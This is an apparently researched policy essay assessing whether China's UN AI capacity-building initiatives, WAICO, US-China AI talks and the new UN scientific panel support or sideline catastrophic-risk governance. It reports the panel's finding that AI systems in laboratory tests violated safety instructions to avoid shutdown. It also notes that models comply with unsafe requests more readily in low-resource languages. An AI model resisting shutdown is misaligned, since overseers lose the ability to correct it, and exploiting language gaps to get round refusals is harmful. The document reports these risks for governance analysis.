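Nuclear energy offers a model for combining capacity-building with catastrophic-risk governance. In their Brookings commentary *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries adopt nuclear technology and builds safety and security standards into its wider training and infrastructure programmes. Their counter-example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They present it as a case of ignoring local risks, such as limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards.

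Bataan is decent evidence that careless technology transfer wastes money, but it is little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the reactor never ran. The IAEA's practice is more relevant, though it only partly fits AI. An accident can start in any country that buys a reactor, so training the operators directly reduces the danger. Clinics that use a chatbot from California or Hangzhou don't make their country a place where a frontier model might escape. Suppliers also have less leverage over AI. A reactor vendor can refuse to deliver until the operators meet a standard, but nobody can attach conditions to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Donors do have leverage over chips and data centres, which add the most to a country's ability to build something dangerous.

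Wiaterek and colleagues also argue that spending on safety pays for itself through economic development. In 2022, a ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP. (Their figure for Africa is unreliable because they equate the $4.12 billion they give as the cost of cybercrime in 2021 with 10% of the continent's GDP, which is actually trillions of dollars.) They credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, partly to security that reassured its users. If they are right, a finance ministry has its own reasons to pay for security, which helps fund an otherwise underfunded public good. But it will probably pay first for protection against fraud and ransomware, which only partly overlap with catastrophic risk.

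Another argument concerns legitimacy. In *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, a Lawfare article, Okolo (2026) warns that rules made by wealthy nations and imposed on everyone else will lack the political support they need to work and will fit badly with local laws and institutions. Okolo wants the United States to fund training for local auditors and regulators, and to arrange exchanges between its standards agency and regulators elsewhere. The article is mostly about American influence, not catastrophic risk, and Okolo expects China to gain influence as Washington withdraws.

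Legitimacy still matters wherever a safety rule needs local enforcement. Officials in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to inspect laboratories and check DNA orders, and they are more likely to do it properly if their governments helped write the rule. A rule about what OpenAI or DeepSeek must test before release doesn't depend on them in the same way. A local auditor who can find bias in a loan system cannot tell whether a frontier model would help make a pathogen, because that takes specialist biologists and the developer's cooperation. But that auditor could be the first to notice and report a model that misbehaves after release.

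### What China does about frontier risk at home

The division-of-labour version of the argument requires China to take catastrophic risk seriously outside its development diplomacy. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in July 2024, the signs that China did so were promising but vague. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, traced the concern from a few elite scientists around 2020 to a policy document from that same month, in which the Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

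It was unclear which dangers the party meant. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI safety" can refer to anything from loss of control to politically sensitive content. Sheehan ruled out censorship because the party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section and listed AI safety near biosecurity and disaster relief. But a later official explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did not explicitly mention frontier risks.

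In February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. It also showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself, although some of its member institutions tested for catastrophic risks. Its English name put "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name put "development" first.

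The document that CnAISDA presented at its launch states the safety-capacity version of the argument well. It includes early-warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and urges leading countries to help others with platforms for safety testing. The UN resolution, adopted seven months earlier, contains neither. However, CnAISDA is a network of research institutions with an unclear relationship to the government, so its proposals do not commit Beijing.

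The same document fits poorly with the division-of-labour version, because it makes the UN the central platform for consultations on AI governance. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang similarly said at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that China was ready to discuss robust rules for AI under the UN framework. Chinese officials do not propose that the UN limit itself to development, so the division of labour is closer to what China does than to what its officials recommend.

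More evidence was available by 2026. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, one of CnAISDA's members, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". His speech and Ding's appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns on the dangers of superhuman AI. MIRI collected encouraging statements but did not weigh them against what Chinese companies or regulators do.

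Official statements may not constrain developers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of safety commitments from an industry alliance, but in mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's work abroad had not yet led to substantive safety policy at home, particularly rigorous testing of frontier models. Chinese regulators have the power to require tests. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of mandatory registration and testing that began as a way to control online information. Regulators have since applied it to the labelling of AI-generated content, to companion chatbots and, more recently, to AI agents. Only the rules on agents come close to addressing loss of control, and none of these uses concerns biological weapons.

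China's priorities could also shift. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the balance depends on how China's leaders see its economy and technological position. If they think China is falling behind, they may give safety less priority. This weakens the division-of-labour version but gives little support to the diversion claim, because in this account safety competes with economic growth at home, not with training seminars for other countries.

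### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, made no progress. According to Singer, the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

The talks resumed in 2026 on better terms. In May, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, the two governments held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement during a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A summit between Trump and Xi in Washington that month ended without a formal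 AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), but the governments agreed on another round in November and on the channel for incidents.

In November, Bessent called the new talks a dialogue on "SI", short for superintelligence, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

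Discussing AI risk alongside tariffs is a reason for caution, because negotiators will find it easier to propose that Washington loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Singer and Sheehan both reject any such deal. Sheehan argues that a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly.

Sheehan expects no binding agreement soon and recommends what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did. They would exchange some methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and each would learn how well the other understands the problem. Some techniques improve both safety and capability, and Sheehan suggests sharing those that improve safety much more, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He accepts that this approach may not be enough.

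These talks support only the weaker form of the argument, that the two efforts can proceed side by side. There is no sign that one helped the other. Singer attributes the better prospects in 2026 to more capable models and more Chinese investment in safety, and he doesn't mention development diplomacy.

### The countries that the talks leave out

In the resolution, the Assembly promised developing countries a voice in AI governance, but a deal between the United States and China gives them none. Singer says the two powers must build the foundation for everyone else, which assumes that everyone else will accept it. Okolo's warning about imposed rules applies fully, at least to the protections that other countries would have to enforce.

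Safety testing is a public good, so Ghana benefits from better testing in San Francisco and Hangzhou even if no Ghanaian diplomat took part in the talks. That is a less convincing reason to leave other countries out of decisions about how much risk to accept, because the United States and China stand to gain the most from frontier AI while other countries would share the damage. In the invented example, A and B might accept a 9.8% chance of catastrophe that C, D and E would refuse. The two powers could also agree on restrictions that affect other countries. For example, a badly drafted version of the protocol they discussed in May could block a legitimate company in Lagos as well as terrorists.

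The incident channel has a similar gap. If a model escapes or a new kind of cyberattack begins to spread, a warning shared only between Washington and Beijing won't help a hospital in Nairobi. The two governments could easily pass their alerts on to other countries, but the alerts would be useful only where somebody has the training and authority to act on them, which capacity-building could provide.

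## What China and the UN did after the resolution

By December 2026, China and the UN had done enough to allow a rough check of two predictions, though they had published very little about results. If development diplomacy pushes catastrophic risk aside, the programmes that followed the resolution should contain little about severe dangers, and the UN should have paid less attention to them as the programmes grew. If development diplomacy and work on catastrophic risk help each other, some of the training and money should have reached people who test models or respond to incidents.

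### China's two action plans

On 23 September 2024, less than three months after the Assembly adopted the resolution, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a UN summit in New York. Most of the plan is development work with the Global South on joint research, exchange programmes, AI literacy and data resources. But AI Safety in China also noted two items that the resolution lacks: China's support for "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks, standards and governance" that reflect developing countries' interests, and its support for joint risk assessments.

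Interoperable frameworks would let one country use another's test results, which would help governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. But the wording covers tests for biased loan decisions as well as tests for help with pathogens. In the same month, a Chinese standards committee listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in a domestic safety framework. Joint assessments based on that list would be an example of safety work within capacity-building, but China does not appear to have announced any.

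Brookings reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, called at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026 for organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. This was the closest thing to follow-through on the resolution. How much it helps with catastrophic risk will depend on which tests the participants contribute, because most benchmarks measure ordinary performance.

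China issued its second plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as a potential international public good that also brings "unprecedented risk challenges". It covers digital infrastructure, help for the Global South, risk testing and the sharing of information about threats. Caroli and Mande note in a CSIS commentary that the plan makes the UN the main forum for AI governance and ties rule-making to closing the digital divide. China was therefore willing to address safety and development in one document. However, the plan only lists what governments should do and does not set up a programme with a budget.

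### The Group of Friends and the training programmes

China and Zambia held the first meeting of their "group of friends" on AI capacity-building in New York on 3 December 2024. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal club of states that coordinate on a subject. Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* reports that representatives of more than 80 countries and several UN agencies attended, and describes the group as a direct follow-up to the resolution and the 2024 action plan. Prudence Kaoma, a senior official in Zambia's finance ministry, expected the group to narrow the AI divide and support the UN's role in governance. Fu Cong spoke of fairness, inclusiveness and multilateralism. Lingua Sinica objects that China uses such terms to promote state-centred rules over individual rights, an objection that does not concern catastrophic risk.

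Officials from developing countries have also attended Chinese AI seminars, but China does not appear to have published the curricula. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a course on incident response would be evidence for the safety-capacity argument, while a course on crop forecasting would help farmers but have no bearing on catastrophic risk.

Xi Jinping made a larger and more specific offer in July 2026, pledging 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, that is fewer than eight places per country per year. So few places could hardly take up all of a foreign ministry's attention, as the diversion claim requires. They could improve safety if they went to the right people, since eight trained staff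 would be a decent start for a small country's AI incident team.

Xi also promised centres for AI applications with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. China had already opened one for the BRICS countries in Beijing in July 2024. He offered to promote "Mazu", a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI, in 30 countries. This will be the easiest pledge to check, because anyone can count the countries and see whether the warnings match the storms that occur.

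In July 2026, some experts at a meeting convened by Brookings, which summarised their remarks without names, suggested that China had delivered capacity-building more through open-source model releases than through diplomatic commitments. *China's AI push to the Global South*, published by a Chinese business school in CKGSB Knowledge, reports that two months later Xi proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, with cooperation on large language models and technical training. If those experts are right, testing models before release matters more for preventing misuse than anything in the training programmes. The same experts saw Chinese companies moving toward staged releases, which would leave more time for testing, but attributed this to commercial pressure.

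### What WAICO is supposed to do

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

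RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, is more specific, listing WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's objectives include widening access to AI and promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" systems, but its main functions do not include testing frontier models, reporting incidents or setting capability thresholds. The standards work could include these later, but WAICO currently has no mechanism for achieving its safety aim.

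China's 2025 plan put the UN at the centre, but a year later China founded WAICO, which the Chinese financial outlet Caixin described as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

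Because WAICO is small, it could in principle agree on stricter rules than 193 states can. But it includes only one of the two countries that build nearly all frontier models, so it could not decide how American companies test theirs. It could still set safety conditions for the technology its members exchange, similar to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Participants in the Brookings discussion described WAICO as more about optics than clear commitments. That was a fair judgement a week after the signing, but a better test will be whether WAICO's first standards include anything on dangerous capabilities.

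### Who joined and who stayed out

In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. This was accurate at the time. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had formally announced that it would join WAICO before the July ceremony.

Two months after Basu wrote, ten African and twelve Asian countries signed, as did Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cameroon were among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, as recorded in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That made 37. (The Brookings participants spoke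 of "few African participants", but by these counts there were ten at the first ceremony and thirteen by the end of the month.)

No Western country signed, and most developing countries also stayed out. More than 140 countries had sponsored the 2024 resolution, so over a hundred of its sponsors had not joined WAICO by the end of July. Support shrank as the commitment grew. Sponsoring a non-binding resolution requires almost nothing of a country, attending a meeting in New York takes an afternoon, and joining an organisation publicly associates the country with it.

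Even signing on to WAICO is weak evidence of loyalty to China. Kazakhstan's president said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, but three weeks before the signing, his country had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as benefiting from both American and Chinese investment but in a "very precarious spot". Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama also joined Pax Silica in June.

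Developing countries also have more suppliers than before. In 2025, CSIS wrote that they increasingly faced a choice between the United States and China. By October 2026, *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani 2026), also published by CSIS, described new choices as India and the Gulf states expanded their offerings alongside China.

More choice gives buyers more bargaining power, which a cautious government could use to ask for test results or a security guarantee. But it also weakens any supplier that wants to attach safety conditions, because the buyer can go elsewhere. An approach like the nuclear agency's would work only if the main suppliers applied similar conditions, so it would depend on the United States and China.

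Governments have other worries about Chinese technology. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab research group, lists surveillance exports, opaque debt and long-term dependence on Chinese systems. These worries may explain some of the absences from WAICO, but they have little to do with loss of control or biological weapons. The paper also finds visible support for China's approach to AI governance in countries including Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba.

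### The money and the new UN bodies

It is unclear whether Secretary-General Guterres delivered the report on developing countries' challenges that the resolution had requested. By September 2025 he had published *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for AI Capacity Building*, which attracted attention, but it is probably a different document, since it deals with how to pay for capacity-building.

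The options under discussion include a Global Fund on AI, a platform to coordinate regional funds, and a system for donations in kind (Mishra and Manger, 2025, *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*). Mishra and Manger warn that technology companies could use donations to buy political influence or privileged access to markets. If OpenAI or Alibaba paid for a safety auditor's training, the auditor may also hesitate to criticise that company's models. In July 2026, the fund was still a proposal.

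On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity and assess the evidence every year. The Dialogue brings governments together for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, to discuss safety, capacity-building, open-source AI and the compatibility of national rules. Mishra and Manger found that the UN office supporting both bodies had secured only a handful of posts.

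Both bodies came out of the Global Digital Compact, a broader UN agreement of September 2024, and the advice of the Secretary-General's expert group. China's resolution therefore deserves little credit for them. But it did not prevent them, and they gave the UN its most explicit scientific assessment of catastrophic AI risk.

### What the scientists told governments

The UN panel, whose members include two scientists from China and two from the United States, published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weaker methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One danger is that AI could give novices the skill to do harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Another is that people could lose control of highly autonomous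 systems. Reliable ways to keep control of them are lacking, and in laboratory settings AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or because people misuse it (United Nations, 2026).

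The panel also connects severe risk to capacity. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside check. The possible remedies the panel mentions include national and regional AI safety institutes and technical secondments for regulators. The resolution left out these forms of capacity-building.

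One of its findings is that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A developer might show that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but miss that it complies in a less common language. Speakers of that language can find the flaw, and fixing it protects everyone, because an attacker anywhere could exploit it with a translation tool. The speakers would still need biologists or security experts to judge whether the answer was dangerous. Training these testers in developing countries contributes directly to frontier safety, which makes it the best concrete example for the safety-capacity argument.

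Open-weight models let a country keep sensitive data at home and prevent a foreign supplier from cutting off access. But they have weaker protection against misuse, which the panel wants addressed as the models approach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. This concern applies to both Chinese and American efforts to promote open models as development aid.

The panel has put catastrophic risk on the UN's agenda, but it has not asked any government to take specific action. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A full report is due in 2027.

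### What governments did with the findings in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent only a working-level delegation, whose speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia had asked for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight".

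The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, not a negotiated agreement. CADE lists its recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. Catastrophic risk is not on that list, although the panel had warned of it five days before the meeting. This omission is some of the best evidence in the follow-up for the diversion claim, but it is not proof. The agenda did include one plenary on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and another that covered human oversight. Governments also came with development as their priority, and many would have done so without China.

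*Governing AI Together*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, rights groups and academics, describes a Geneva gathering where some participants called for agreed red lines and for developers to have obligations on controllability. They also wanted more finance and a safety system that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West. This is almost exactly the complementarity claim, but it came from a multistakeholder event and does not commit any government.

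The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, asked in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing multilateral commitments to be backed by financing and measurable progress.

Experts at the Brookings discussion two weeks later were cautiously positive. Several said the panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the Geneva debate abstract. They also noted that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

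### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a single text covering both human control of AI and its benefits. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

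The compact's disclosure and independent checks come close to the frontier-safety agenda. "Beneficial use" is vaguer, and could cover a hospital chatbot in Britain or training for regulators in Zambia. The G20 is a promising place to try because it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union. But it works by consensus, and Washington has rejected global control of AI. The compact is still a plan, and its text has not been written.

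### Promises, activities and results

Almost all that China and the UN can show so far is meetings, documents and signatures, which don't measure whether a country has become better at using AI or at protecting itself. Useful measures would include how many trained officials still work on AI a year later, how many countries have someone who can act on an incident alert, and how many can test a model in their own languages. There seems to be no independent evaluation of the programmes on any of these measures.

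| Initiative | Promised | Completed by December 2026 | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2024 and 2025 action plans | Shared risk frameworks, joint risk assessments, development cooperation | Both plans published; a Chinese institute's call to pool model evaluations | No evaluation known |
| Group of Friends | Coordination on capacity-building | First meeting, with more than 80 countries | No evaluation known |
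| Chinese training and technology | 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres, weather warnings in 30 countries | Seminars; a BRICS centre in Beijing | No evaluation or curricula known |
| WAICO | Common standards, interoperability, open-source support | Founding agreement, with 37 signatories by 31 July 2026 | Too early to measure |
| Secretary-General's reporting | Report on developing countries' challenges | Separate report on financing options; requested report unclear | Global Fund on AI still a proposal in July 2026 |
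| UN Scientific Panel | Yearly scientific assessments | Preliminary report, with warnings of catastrophic outcomes | No evaluation of its effect on policy known |
| Global Dialogue | Regular talks among all UN members | Geneva meeting, with 163 countries | No evaluation known |
| Manchester Compact | One text on oversight, disclosure, checks and beneficial use | Announcement only | None possible yet |
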